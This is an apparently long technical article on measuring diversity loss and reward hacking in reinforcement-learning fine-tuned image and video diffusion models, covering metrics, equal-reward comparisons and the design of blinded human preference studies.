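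Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect differences that the mean and covariance miss. In the version that Passaro and colleagues use,

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[\rho(x,y)]-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\rho(x,x')]-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\rho(y,y')]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ come from the fine-tuned model, $y$ and $y'$ come from the reference model, and $\rho$ is a power of the distance between two images. If the two models produce the same distribution, images are on average as far from the other model's images as from their own model's, and the result is zero. The team measures distance in the generator's own compressed image format, which avoids the need for another vision network. Liu and colleagues warn that this format may fail to capture differences that matter to viewers.

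Generalised recall estimates how much of the reference model's range a fine-tuned model keeps. Researchers draw a sphere in feature space around each generated image, extending to its tenth-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of the reference model's images that fall inside at least one sphere. A stray generated image can inflate recall because its neighbours are distant, which makes its sphere large. Recall also falls when a model becomes varied in a new way. For example, CADS, a training-free sampling method that adds noise to the prompt's embedding, gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a higher DreamSim diversity than usual (0.78 against 0.75), but its recall was only 0.66.

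### When faults count as variety

None of these diversity measures accounts for image quality. Suppose a collapsed model's four images all lie 0.02 apart, and then noise in one of them moves it to 0.50 from the other three. The average pairwise distance rises from 0.02 to 0.26, even though the only change is that one image got worse.

DRIFT, a method from Liu and colleagues, rewards each image for differing from others in its group. They warn that noisy or low-quality images can earn exaggerated rewards this way, so they cap the bonus.

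Some artefacts affect all images in much the same way. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow models. Grid-like patterns and stripes appeared late in training, and at the affected checkpoints they appeared for almost every prompt. A pattern that every image shares would probably raise drift more than it raised the distance between images.

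Images that don't follow the prompt can also raise measured diversity. If half the images for "a cat wearing ski goggles" lack the goggles, the average distance between images rises. McAllister and colleagues report that the untuned model, sampled without the usual steering towards the prompt, had high diversity but poor quality and poor agreement with the prompt. Some of the diversity that training removes is therefore undesirable. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring distances only among images that pass a check for quality and prompt match, and by reporting how many images failed.

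### What lowers diversity

McAllister and colleagues compared the effects of three rewards: PickScore, an alignment reward, and PickScore plus a tenth of the alignment reward. For the alignment reward, they asked the same vision-language model used in ArtifactReward whether the image matched its caption. A more confident "yes" earned a higher reward.

They trained the model on each reward with Flow-GRPO and with their own algorithm. Theirs generates two images from the same starting noise, with small random variations along the way, and adjusts the denoising steps towards whichever image scores higher. They trained without a KL penalty, since a penalty could have masked differences between the algorithms. Their main diversity measure came from OneIG-Bench, a benchmark with 1,120 prompts, and they generated four images for each prompt. The results closely matched those of a further test, which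 measured DreamSim diversity on 3,200 other prompts.

Diversity fell under all three rewards. It fell fastest with PickScore and slowest with the alignment reward, which suggests that rewarding a match to the caption allows more varied pictures than rewarding attractiveness. However, the comparison is by training time, and PickScore was also the easiest to optimise, so some of the difference may be because the model had learned less from the alignment reward by the same point. Matching the rewards directly wouldn't settle this because they have different scales, but comparing the models at equal scores on a held-out measure might.

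The alignment reward also improved HPSv2, the team's independent measure of human preference, by less. The combined reward gave the best HPSv2 scores under the team's own algorithm and the most reliable prompt matching, so they recommend it over PickScore alone.

Guidance lowered diversity further. Classifier-free guidance is a common way to make a generator follow its prompt more closely. At each denoising step the sampler runs the network with the prompt and without it, then exaggerates the difference:

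$$v=v_{\text{without}}+w\,(v_{\text{with}}-v_{\text{without}})$$

A guidance strength of $w=1$ means no exaggeration. McAllister and colleagues repeated the training at strengths of 1, 2 and 4.5. Stronger guidance improved prompt match and preference scores but reduced diversity. The gap between strengths was very large before training and narrowed as training went on. Anyone comparing a fine-tuned model with its reference therefore needs to use the same guidance for both, or the comparison will mix the effects of training and sampling.

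The team's algorithm lost diversity faster than Flow-GRPO per epoch, but it also gained reward much faster. It reached one chosen level of the combined reward 19 times faster in computing time. When the team compared the two algorithms at equal reward, both had lost about the same amount of diversity. A comparison after equal training would have made the team's algorithm look worse only because it had gained more reward by then.

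### Sameness between seeds and between prompts

Liu and colleagues studied collapse between seeds. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 45 animal prompts and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with more complex scenes. The figures below are for training on PickScore.

| Model | DreamSim | CLIP distance | Recall | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untuned | 0.748 | 0.268 | 1.000 | 79.0 |
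| Trained with GRPO | 0.380 | 0.111 | 0.199 | 36.9 |
| Trained with DRIFT | 0.570 | 0.143 | 0.297 | 44.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, untuned | 0.647 | 0.213 | 1.000 | 72.7 |
| Trained with GRPO | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0.069 | 36.2 |
| Trained with DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.124 | 0.172 | 44.0 |

GRPO roughly halved the diversity of both models. DRIFT recovered part of the loss, but its models were still much less diverse than the untuned ones on every measure.

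Besides its diversity bonus, DRIFT adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training. It also generates twice as many images as it needs and trains only on a cluster of similar ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this preserves variety by removing images with extreme rewards, which would otherwise narrow the model's output too quickly. In one test with 16 images per prompt, training on the eight clustered images gave a DreamSim diversity of 0.58, against 0.47 for training on all 16.

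DRIFT's training bonus uses DreamSim distances, so the DreamSim column isn't an independent test of the method. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the other columns as complementary evidence. But CLIP is one of the three networks behind DreamSim, so a model trained to spread out its DreamSim embeddings will probably spread out its CLIP embeddings too. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT's average advantage over the other training methods was 36 per cent on DreamSim, 25 per cent on CLIP distance, 17 per cent on recall and 9 per cent on Vendi. We would expect that ordering if part of the gain were specific to DreamSim. The larger model doesn't show the same pattern, since its gain was 81 per cent on recall, though from a very low base, and between 11 and 15 per cent on the other metrics.

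Liu and colleagues' proof that the bonus leaves the optimal model unchanged is also flawed. If it were correct, the bonus could not alter the optimum of unconstrained training, which according to Jena and colleagues' lemma is a model that always draws the same image. The proof relies on a standard result about rewarding each step for the change in some quantity, here diversity. The result holds only if that quantity ends at the same value whatever the model does. In DRIFT, the final diversity depends on what the model does, so the changes add up to a bonus for the diversity of the finished image. An image with a reward of 8.9 and a bonus of 0.5 then scores higher than an image with a reward of 9 and no bonus. Passaro and colleagues derive the same bonus by adding a diversity term to the training objective, which better explains why it works.

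Chen and colleagues studied how images generated for different prompts come to look alike, which they call preference mode collapse. They argue that every reward model has biases, and that training drives the generator towards a single style those biases favour. In one example, a prompt asked for minimalism and the generator produced an oily, over-rendered picture, which HPSv2.1 scored highly. When they added "realistic" to the prompt, the score for the same picture dropped closer to what a person would give it.

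The DivGenBench benchmark has 3,200 prompts, divided equally among identity, style, layout and tone. Each prompt names an attribute, so a model that can produce the full range of attributes should produce visibly different pictures. Four scores measure how much the faces, artistic styles, arrangements of objects, and photographic qualities such as exposure vary. Existing methods tended to repeat the same kind of face, style, layout or tone across prompts that asked for different ones. They had either low diversity or low preference scores.

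The team's own method, D²-Align, learns a correction to the reward model's representation of the prompt, then trains the generator on the corrected score. They report that it improved both diversity and preference, but they also designed the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

A model could pass DivGenBench while drawing the same picture for every seed, provided it followed each prompt. It could also do well on within-prompt distances while giving every picture the same glossy finish, as long as poses and backgrounds varied. The two failures probably have different causes. Jena and colleagues' lemma explains the loss of variety between seeds, but not why a model would ignore a request for minimalism. A biased reward model is a more natural explanation for the latter, and correcting the reward is a sensible remedy.

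### Comparing models at equal reward

Reward hacking tends to worsen as training continues, so comparing models after equal training partly measures which one has optimized the reward further. Passaro and colleagues use an unusually explicit protocol to remove that difference.

1. Choose a reward threshold. They used 0.95 and 0.96 on GenEval, which checks whether the right objects appear in the right arrangement, and 0.96 on a test of how well the image renders written text.
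2. Train each configuration with three random seeds and the same computing budget.
3. For each training seed, take the first checkpoint that reaches the threshold. If any of the three runs never reaches it, the configuration doesn't count as having reached that level.
4. Generate 64 images per prompt and compute drift and diversity within each prompt.
5. Call two configurations tied if their averages differ by no more than the larger of their standard deviations across training seeds.
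6. Give no credit for a metric that uses the same network as a configuration's training signal, or a closely related one.

The team also reports ImageReward and PickScore but, because these score single images, doesn't use them to measure reward hacking.

They compared one checkpoint from each of several published algorithms at a GenEval reward of about 0.95. In the table, speed is the time to reach the threshold relative to Flow-GRPO. The DreamSim figures use the smaller of the two scales.

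| Algorithm | Speed | DreamSim diversity | Drift (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | 0.302 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 1 | 0.155 | 114 |
| RSM | 6 times faster | 0.142 | 133 |
| DiffusionNFT | 24 times faster | 0.109 | 144 |
| AWM | 8 times faster | 0.095 | 159 |

In these results, AWM kept less than two thirds of Flow-GRPO's diversity at equal reward, whereas McAllister and colleagues found that two algorithms lost diversity about equally. The way a model is trained can therefore affect how much diversity it keeps at a given reward. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule, because the algorithms' default settings may also differ in how strongly they hold the model near the reference.

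Ranking these four algorithms by least drift or by most diversity gives the same order. But the two measures can change independently. Passaro and colleagues added a DreamSim diversity bonus to RAM, which already had a KL penalty. On the text-rendering task, the bonus raised diversity by 17 per cent at the same penalty weight, while drift from the reference model stayed almost the same.

The team also tried bonuses based on MMD and on the Fréchet distance. The MMD bonus rewards an image for being far from the fine-tuned model's other images and close to the reference model's. At a GenEval reward of 0.96, diversity was 0.174 with the KL penalty alone, 0.193 with the Fréchet bonus, 0.196 with the MMD bonus and 0.225 with the DreamSim bonus. The paper's headline gain of 29 per cent comes from the DreamSim bonus.

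The rule about related metrics only partly removes the risk of bias in that last figure. To keep the test separate from the training signal, Passaro and colleagues measure diversity with DreamSim's OpenCLIP branch, which none of their bonuses uses. But DreamSim's developers tuned it to reproduce human judgements of similarity, so its branches may share some biases. The gains of 11 and 13 per cent from the other bonuses are safer evidence.

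Three training seeds give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs. At a reward of 0.95, the MMD version had a diversity of 0.200, with a standard deviation of 0.015. The best version with only a KL penalty had a diversity of 0.184, with a standard deviation of 0.006. The difference of 0.016 barely exceeds the larger standard deviation, so it counts as a win on the rounded figures, but one unusual run could have made it a tie.

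Liu and colleagues measure the gain in diversity between checkpoints with about the same reward, and the gain in reward between checkpoints with about the same diversity. Exact matches are rarely available, so they pick DRIFT checkpoints slightly beyond the baseline's level on the matched metric, which makes the estimates conservative. The two gains come from separate comparisons, so a single DRIFT model may not achieve both.

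### How the choice of checkpoint can hide a failure

Suppose a model goes through the following invented training run.

| Step | Reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 300 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

A team that reports each baseline at its last checkpoint before collapse would publish the results for step 200. Readers would see a respectable reward and a modest loss of diversity, with no sign that the baseline fails soon afterwards. If the team's own method reached a reward of 0.93 with a diversity of 0.18, it would appear from the table to gain reward by losing diversity. At equal reward, however, it would have more than four times the baseline's diversity.

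Stopping training before collapse is reasonable for someone who wants a usable model. In a comparison of methods, though, it helps the baseline, because a person watches for signs of trouble and stops the run in time. As with held-out scores, a measure that was used to choose the checkpoint can't also provide a fair evaluation of it.

Faults can also appear and disappear between checkpoints. In McAllister and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run, strong horizontal stripes covered the images at epoch 830 but were gone by epoch 835. A team that reported only epoch 835 could have left out the stripes unintentionally.

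Taking the first checkpoint past a threshold removes most of this discretion, but rewards fluctuate, so that checkpoint is more likely than usual to have crossed by luck. Checkpoints may also be too far apart. RSM jumped from 0.94 to 0.97 between two of them, so Passaro and colleagues had to evaluate it at 0.94, slightly below the level they used for most of the other methods. A method that never reaches the threshold is excluded from the comparison, even if it would be the best choice for someone content with a lower reward.

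Plotting diversity against reward for every checkpoint, as Liu and colleagues do for some of their comparisons, avoids most of these problems. The plot shows where each method starts to collapse and whether one method is better throughout or only at high rewards. But it can't show whether two models with the same reward produce equally good pictures. GenEval and text-rendering scores check fairly concrete properties, so equal scores mean roughly equal success at the task. With PickScore or HPSv2, two models may reach the same score, one by making better pictures and the other by over-saturating the colours.

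## Running a blinded human preference study

The only way to find out whether people prefer a fine-tuned model's pictures is to ask them. In a blinded preference study, raters compare two models' outputs for the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and choose the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

Automatic scores are a poor substitute for human ratings. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) tested LAFITE, a generator trained partly on a loss that uses CLIP. LAFITE scored 0.82 on CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its caption, while real photographs with their own captions scored 0.76. But people rated the match at 3.73 out of 5 for LAFITE and 4.78 for the photographs.

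Few published human evaluations give enough detail for a reader to judge them. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation from 2017 to 2022, and 20 of them included a human evaluation. Four of those 20 stated how many ratings each sample received, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

### Choosing what raters see

The most direct test for reward hacking is to have people choose between pictures from the fine-tuned model and its reference model. If the proxy reward has risen but people prefer the reference model's pictures, the model has hacked the reward. When people compare two fine-tuned models and one has trained further on the reward, their preference partly reflects that difference. Comparing the first checkpoint at which each model reaches a set reward, as Passaro and colleagues do when measuring diversity, removes much of this problem.

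Another option is to follow one model through training. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) does this for language models that write code for short animations, where three vision-language models vote on each video to set the reward. People assessed a 7B model's output before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, which took about 30 hours per model. For a 32B model, people agreed with the automatic judges 86.9 per cent of the time after reinforcement learning, which the paper takes as a sign that the model had not learned to fool the judges. It would be more telling to know whether the judges' mistakes shifted during training towards passing videos that people reject, but a single agreement figure can't show this.

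The study should use prompts that were not used in training, because a model can improve on its training prompts without improving on others. Otani and colleagues estimated how many prompts a study needs by repeatedly drawing random subsets from 1,000 captions and recalculating each model's average rating. With few prompts, the ranking of the four generators could change by chance. They needed more than 100 prompts for consistent conclusions, and they also recommend more than 500 samples for a stable ranking. Those generators differed a great deal, with average realism ratings from 1.77 to 3.09 out of 5. The ratings of a fine-tuned model and its reference model may be much closer, in which case the study needs more prompts.

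Both models should use the same random seeds and the same number of denoising steps. Otherwise, one model may win a comparison because it started from luckier noise. Matching seeds matters less after heavy fine-tuning, when the same noise may lead the two models to quite different pictures.

A program should draw the images at random from everything the models produced, because researchers who pick "typical" examples by hand can easily favour their own method without meaning to. If some outputs must be excluded, for example because a safety filter blanked them, researchers should apply the same rule to both models and report how many outputs they removed from each. Images from both models should also have the same size and format. Otani and colleagues found published studies that mixed resolutions. Doing so can make one model look worse and also reveals which model made which image.

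### Hiding which model made which

Raters shouldn't see model names, including in file names or page addresses. The program should also randomly choose which model appears on the left in each comparison. If raters were undecided on a third of comparisons and clicked the left image in 60 per cent of those, a model that always appeared on the left would gain about three percentage points from its position alone.

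In a single-blind study, the raters don't know which model made which output, but the researchers do. In a double-blind study, the people who run the sessions and handle the data don't know either. A website that randomises the order of the outputs removes most opportunities for a researcher to influence a rater. Researchers can still influence the result afterwards by excluding raters or comparisons or by choosing how to count ties, so they should set the rules for these decisions before they learn which model is which.

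Models trained hard on a reward often develop a recognisable style, such as over-saturated colour or a glossy, cartoon-like finish, which can defeat both kinds of blinding. After a dozen comparisons, a rater may be able to tell the models apart without labels. This is a serious problem if the rater knows which method produces the style and hopes the other one wins, but it does little harm if the rater has no stake in the result and simply likes or dislikes the style.

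The largest human evaluation described here may not have been fully blind. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, call their study of generated videos double-blind. The videos appeared side by side in random order, and voters couldn't see their results until they had finished. But about half of the fifteen voters had co-written the paper, which describes one rival method's videos as over-colourised and over-stylised and another's as blurry. Voters who had helped write those descriptions could probably tell which method had made many of the videos.

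Researchers can't remove the style, because it is part of what raters are judging, but they can recruit raters with no connection to the project, limit the number of comparisons each person makes, and mix in outputs from other models. They can also ask raters at the end to guess which outputs came from the same model. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and the report should include that result. If authors vote, reporting their votes separately would show whether they differ from everyone else's.

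### Wording the questions

Raters should judge image quality and prompt match separately, because a model can improve on one and get worse on the other, and a single question about overall preference would not show this. In Otani and colleagues' test on photograph captions, GLIDE's images looked more realistic than CogView2's (2.56 versus 2.19) but matched the captions less well (2.96 versus 3.55).

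The wording affects how much raters agree. Otani and colleagues tried two versions of their questions on 200 images, half of them real. One version used ordinary five-point scales. The other described the options more precisely. For example, it asked whether an image looked real or AI-generated, and one of its options for prompt match was that the image "has a few minor discrepancies". The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's α,

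$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement among the raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random answers give about 0. The precise wording raised α from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for prompt match.

Otani and colleagues recommend having raters score each image separately rather than choose between images. A comparison shows only which model is better, so a model can win because the other model is weak, and results from different studies are hard to combine. They acknowledge that comparisons are easier for raters and tend to give more consistent answers. A comparison with the reference model seems better for detecting reward hacking, because the question is whether training made the pictures better or worse. Adding some real photographs and asking for individual scores would show how good each model is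 in absolute terms.

Raters also need to be able to mark two outputs as equally good. Otherwise they will guess at random, which pulls the win rate towards 50 per cent. Researchers then have to report how they counted ties. If a model wins 40 per cent of comparisons, loses 18 per cent and ties the rest, its win rate is 69 per cent when ties are excluded and 61 per cent when each tie counts as half a win. Ye and colleagues use these figures to explain their measure, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The difference is 22 points, although their paper prints 32.

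### Checking the raters

Careless raters make two models look more alike than they are. If three in ten answers are random, a true win rate of 60 per cent appears as 57 per cent, and the study needs about twice as many comparisons to detect the difference between the models.

Attention checks are comparisons with a known answer, such as an image that fits the prompt beside one made for an unrelated prompt. Researchers can also repeat an earlier comparison with the sides swapped, to find raters who always click on the same side. They should set the rule for excluding a rater before anyone sees the results.

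A good record on a crowdsourcing site is not enough to qualify someone as a rater. Otani and colleagues compared several ways of screening workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers in one group had each completed more than 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99 per cent, and those in another held the site's "Masters" qualification.

| | Experienced workers | Masters |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per task | 12 seconds | 25 seconds |
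| Agreement on realism (α) | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on prompt match (α) | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Realism of real photographs | 4.78 | 4.58 |
| Realism of Stable Diffusion images | 3.81 | 2.65 |

The Masters saw a gap of 1.93 points between real and generated images, while the experienced workers saw only 0.97. Requiring experienced workers to live in an English-speaking country also substantially raised agreement on realism, to 0.39. Amazon doesn't publish clear criteria for the Masters qualification, so Otani and colleagues suggest combining other filters where it isn't available.

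Even careful raters can disagree. Among Masters, α for realism fell from 0.41 on ordinary photograph captions to 0.13 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts with misspellings and rare words. When 60 people rated the same image, their ratings sometimes formed several separate peaks, which suggests they were applying different standards. An average doesn't show such a split, so it helps to publish the individual ratings.

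Otani and colleagues provide a template for reporting a study. It covers the number of prompts, raters and ratings per image, how the raters were screened and paid, what instructions and interface they were given, and how much they agreed. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) includes its rating guidelines and templates in an appendix, so other teams can repeat the study with the same questions.

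### How many comparisons a study needs

The number of comparisons depends on how small a difference the study needs to detect. Let $p$ be the true win rate, without ties. To detect a difference from 50 per cent with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, a study needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

independent comparisons. The 5 per cent level means that two equally good models would produce a false alarm in one study out of twenty. With 80 per cent power, four studies out of five would detect a true difference of the chosen size.

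| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 195 |
| 70% | about 47 |

Detecting a lead over 50 per cent that is half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons. A study with 100 comparisons can detect severe reward hacking, where people clearly prefer the original model, but it would usually miss a slight decline. A result that doesn't differ significantly from 50 per cent is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good, unless the study was large.

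### When several people rate the same pair

The formula assumes independent comparisons, but several ratings of the same pair are not independent. If one picture shows a cat with five legs, all eight raters may reject it for that reason. Their votes are strong evidence that this picture is worse, but weak evidence about the model's other pictures.

The design effect measures how much this matters. If $m$ people rate each pair,

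$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same pair. Dividing the total number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons that they are worth. If $\rho$ is 0, every rating counts in full. If $\rho$ is 1, everyone gives the same answer for a pair, and the extra raters add nothing.

*DPOK* (2023) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, using ImageReward as the reward. Its human study compared this method with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on a fixed set of images from the original model and gives more weight to those with high rewards. The four prompts asked for a green rabbit, a cat with a dog, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. Each model generated 40 images per prompt. In each query, raters saw two anonymised sets of four images, made from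 the same seeds, and judged which set matched the prompt better and which had better image quality. Eight people answered each query.

If each image appeared once, there were ten queries for each prompt and 40 in total, which gives 320 judgements on each question. The paper doesn't report $\rho$, so the table shows how much information those judgements would provide under different assumed values of $\rho$. The margin of error is for a 95 per cent confidence interval around a win rate near 50 per cent.

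| Assumed ρ | Independent comparisons | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | ±5.5 points |
| 0.1 | 188 | ±7.1 points |
| 0.3 | 103 | ±9.6 points |
| 0.5 | 71 | ±11.6 points |
| 1 | 40 | ±15.5 points |

With a $\rho$ of 0.3, the study could reliably detect only a true win rate of about 64 per cent or more. Recruiting more people wouldn't help much, because 40 queries can't provide more information than 40/0.3, or about 133, independent comparisons. Showing 320 different pairs of sets to one rater each would have required the same number of judgements and provided much more information. Researchers still need some repeated ratings to measure agreement.

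Even 103 is too high for conclusions about prompts in general, because queries that share a prompt are also related. If only one method has learned to draw green rabbits, it will probably win all ten rabbit queries. The team also trained on one prompt at a time and ran the vote on those same four prompts, so the study shows how well each method learned a single request. To account for related queries, researchers can calculate a win rate for each prompt, repeatedly draw whole prompts at random with replacement, and see how much the average varies. With only four prompts, this estimate would be very rough.

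*DPOK* reports that on both questions, raters consistently preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning. This result doesn't show whether the KL penalty helps, because both methods used one. The paper's separate test with and without the penalty relied on automatic scores and sample images.

### Votes on videos

Ye and colleagues ran a much larger study to evaluate DDRL, their data-regularised form of reinforcement learning. DDRL raises the reward while still training the model on a fixed set of real or previously generated examples, which is meant to keep its outputs realistic. They fine-tuned the video model Cosmos2.5 at 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, using two rewards. VideoAlign averages scores for visual quality, motion and prompt match, while VBench, as they used it, averages five measures of consistency, smoothness and appearance.

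The study compared DDRL with the untuned model, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. Flow-GRPO uses a KL penalty with weight β. DanceGRPO has no KL penalty and instead gives all the videos in a training group the same starting noise.

In one vote, people compared videos from 2B models trained for 256 iterations with videos from the untuned model. Training with DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO had raised the VideoAlign reward, but people preferred the untuned model's videos. The table assumes that the bars in the paper's chart follow the order of its legend.

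| Method | Fine-tuned model preferred | Tie | Untuned model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 6% | 62% | 32% |
| Flow-GRPO, β = 0.001 | 4% | 12% | 84% |
| Flow-GRPO, β = 0.01 | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| DDRL | 32% | 52% | 16% |

The first three rows show reward hacking by the strict definition. The paper doesn't give the number of votes behind this chart, but all the percentages are even whole numbers, which suggests 50 votes per comparison or a small multiple of 50. If the votes were independent, 50 would be enough to establish that DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO lost their comparisons, but not that people preferred DDRL to the untuned model, since DDRL would have won by only 16 votes to 8.

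The main study collected about 9,600 votes on videos made from PAI-Bench, a separate test set of 1,044 prompts. Voters gave one overall preference or chose a tie. The table shows DDRL's lead over each alternative, which is its win percentage minus its loss percentage. In the image-to-video tasks, the model also received an opening picture.

| Model, reward and task | Lead over untuned model | Lead over DanceGRPO | Lead over Flow-GRPO |
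|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, VideoAlign, text to video | 22.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| 2B, VideoAlign, image to video | 4.2 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| 2B, VBench, text to video | 8.9 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 2B, VBench, image to video | 15.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 14B, VideoAlign, text to video | 8.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 14B, VideoAlign, image to video | 12.5 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| 14B, VBench, text to video | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 14B, VBench, image to video | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
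| Average | 10.2 | 6.2 | 8.1 |

If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 24 comparisons had about 400. With 400 independent votes and no ties, the margin of error on a lead is about ±10 points, and only six of the leads exceed it. Ties would make the margin smaller, and repeated votes by the same fifteen people would make it larger. DDRL's lead in all 24 comparisons is stronger evidence, although the comparisons are not fully independent, because they share voters and several use the same DDRL model.

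Ye and colleagues generally treat a model as reward-hacked if it earns a higher reward than DDRL but people like its output less. By that standard, DanceGRPO often hacked. On the 2B model's text-to-video task, it raised the VideoAlign reward to 0.715, against 0.604 for DDRL, but voters preferred DDRL's videos. This shows that DDRL was better, but not that DanceGRPO made the model worse than the untuned one. In seven of the eight settings, the untuned model lost to DDRL by more than DanceGRPO did, so voters might well have preferred DanceGRPO's videos to the untuned model's in a direct comparison.

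This result is consistent with the earlier vote, which shows what happened when training continued. To limit hacking in the main study, the team trained for only 128 iterations, averaged the model's weights over training, lowered the learning rate for the larger model, and used more than 15 per cent of their computing budget to find good settings for the other methods. The main study therefore compares reasonably tuned versions of the methods.

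A single question about preference also leaves the reason for a vote unclear. In the run just described, VideoAlign's score for visual quality rose from −0.01 to 0.49 under DanceGRPO, while its score for prompt match fell from 1.69 to 1.50. Voters may have disliked the over-stylised look, the poorer match to the prompt, or both. Asking about each separately would have distinguished these explanations.

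Ye and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render written text accurately, and here they compared checkpoints with similar rewards.

| Method | Text accuracy | DDRL's lead in the vote | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.566 | – | 0.865 | 1.13 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 53.0 | 0.837 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 22.1 | 0.855 | 1.03 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | – | 0.865 | 1.14 |

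The other methods tended to simplify the picture and fill it with large, centred lettering. People noticed this, and the three fine-tuned models ranked in the same order on the held-out scores as in the vote. DDRL's slightly lower text accuracy may explain a little of its lead, but probably not a lead of 22 or 53 points.

This experiment comes close to testing the KL penalty with human raters. The team created the DanceGRPO version by removing the penalty from Flow-GRPO and using the same starting noise for all training images with the same prompt. The two versions had almost identical text accuracy, but DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by a much larger margin than Flow-GRPO did. The change in starting noise could explain part of the difference, and the team reports no direct vote between the two versions.

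Voting on this scale takes a lot of labour, and Ye and colleagues have not found a reliable automatic replacement. They did notice that when a fine-tuned model's error on the original denoising task rose by more than 10 per cent, most of its outputs showed hacking. A sudden rise in reward or a sharp fall in the spread of rewards could also signal hacking. Researchers could use these signs to choose which checkpoints to put to a vote.

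### Asking about diversity

Raters can't detect diversity collapse by comparing one image from each model. They need to see several outputs from each model for the same prompt. DPOK's raters saw four at a time, but judged them only on prompt match and quality.

Jena and colleagues asked raters directly about diversity in a comparison of DRaFT with their own method, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG). AIG uses the untuned model for the early denoising steps, which largely determine the composition, and gradually switches to the DRaFT model for the later ones, which add detail. The study covered Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL, each trained on PickScore and on HPSv2.

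For each of 40 prompts, every model generated 50 images from the same starting noise. A website picked a prompt and one of the four combinations of model and reward at random, selected nine of the 50 images, and showed the AIG and DRaFT versions side by side in shuffled order. Participants chose the better set, or "equal", for diversity, image quality and prompt match. The training prompts came from Pick-a-Pic and the study prompts from a different collection, PartiPrompts, although the team chose those 40 by hand for their complexity.

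The 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes. They strongly preferred AIG for diversity and also preferred it for quality, and its images matched the prompts no worse. The results were similar for all four combinations of model and reward. For these models, then, recovering diversity didn't require lower image quality. However, participants judged quality from the same sets of nine images they used to judge diversity, so a more varied set may have seemed better overall. Asking about quality with single pairs of images would separate the two judgements.

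Participants could vote as often as they liked, and a few voted far more than the rest. Jena and colleagues therefore recalculated the results with equal weight for each person, and the trends barely changed. They conclude that the participants largely agreed with one another, but the recalculation shows only that the heaviest voters had similar preferences to everyone else on average. People could still have disagreed about individual comparisons, and a measure such as Krippendorff's α would have shown whether they did.

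Repeated votes by one person, like repeated ratings of one pair, add less evidence than independent votes would. Each participant cast about 42 votes on average. If two votes by the same person had a correlation of just 0.05, the design effect would be about 3, and 1,500 votes would provide about as much information as 500 independent ones. A strong preference for AIG would still be clear, but small differences between the four combinations might not be.

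This study compares a model fine-tuned without the KL penalty to a combination of that model and the original. Like DPOK's study, it therefore doesn't test the penalty.

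## What raters miss, and what to conclude when they disagree with the metrics

Raters usually see one image from each model at a time, so a model that generates the same attractive image for every seed can win a preference study.

In the earlier example, an untuned model draws three images, with scores of 9, 8 and 5, in 50, 30 and 20 per cent of cases. If the raters agree with those scores, a collapsed model that always draws the best image ties half of its comparisons with the untuned model and wins the rest. Its win rate is 75 per cent if a tie counts as half a win, and 100 per cent if ties are excluded. Adding raters and prompts would only make that result look more certain.

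Collapse can even be the best way to win. Let $p(x)$ be the density with which the fine-tuned model draws image $x$ for some prompt, and let $w(x)$ be the chance that raters prefer $x$ to a random image from the reference model. The win rate is

$$W(p)=\int p(x)\,w(x)\,dx$$

This has the same form as the expected reward, with $w$ in place of $r$, so the lemma by Jena and colleagues also applies. Unless several images tie for the highest $w$, the model with the highest possible win rate always generates the same image. A team that chooses checkpoints by win rate may therefore be selecting for collapse.

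Votes on single images therefore share the weakness that led Passaro and colleagues not to use ImageReward or PickScore as tests for reward hacking.

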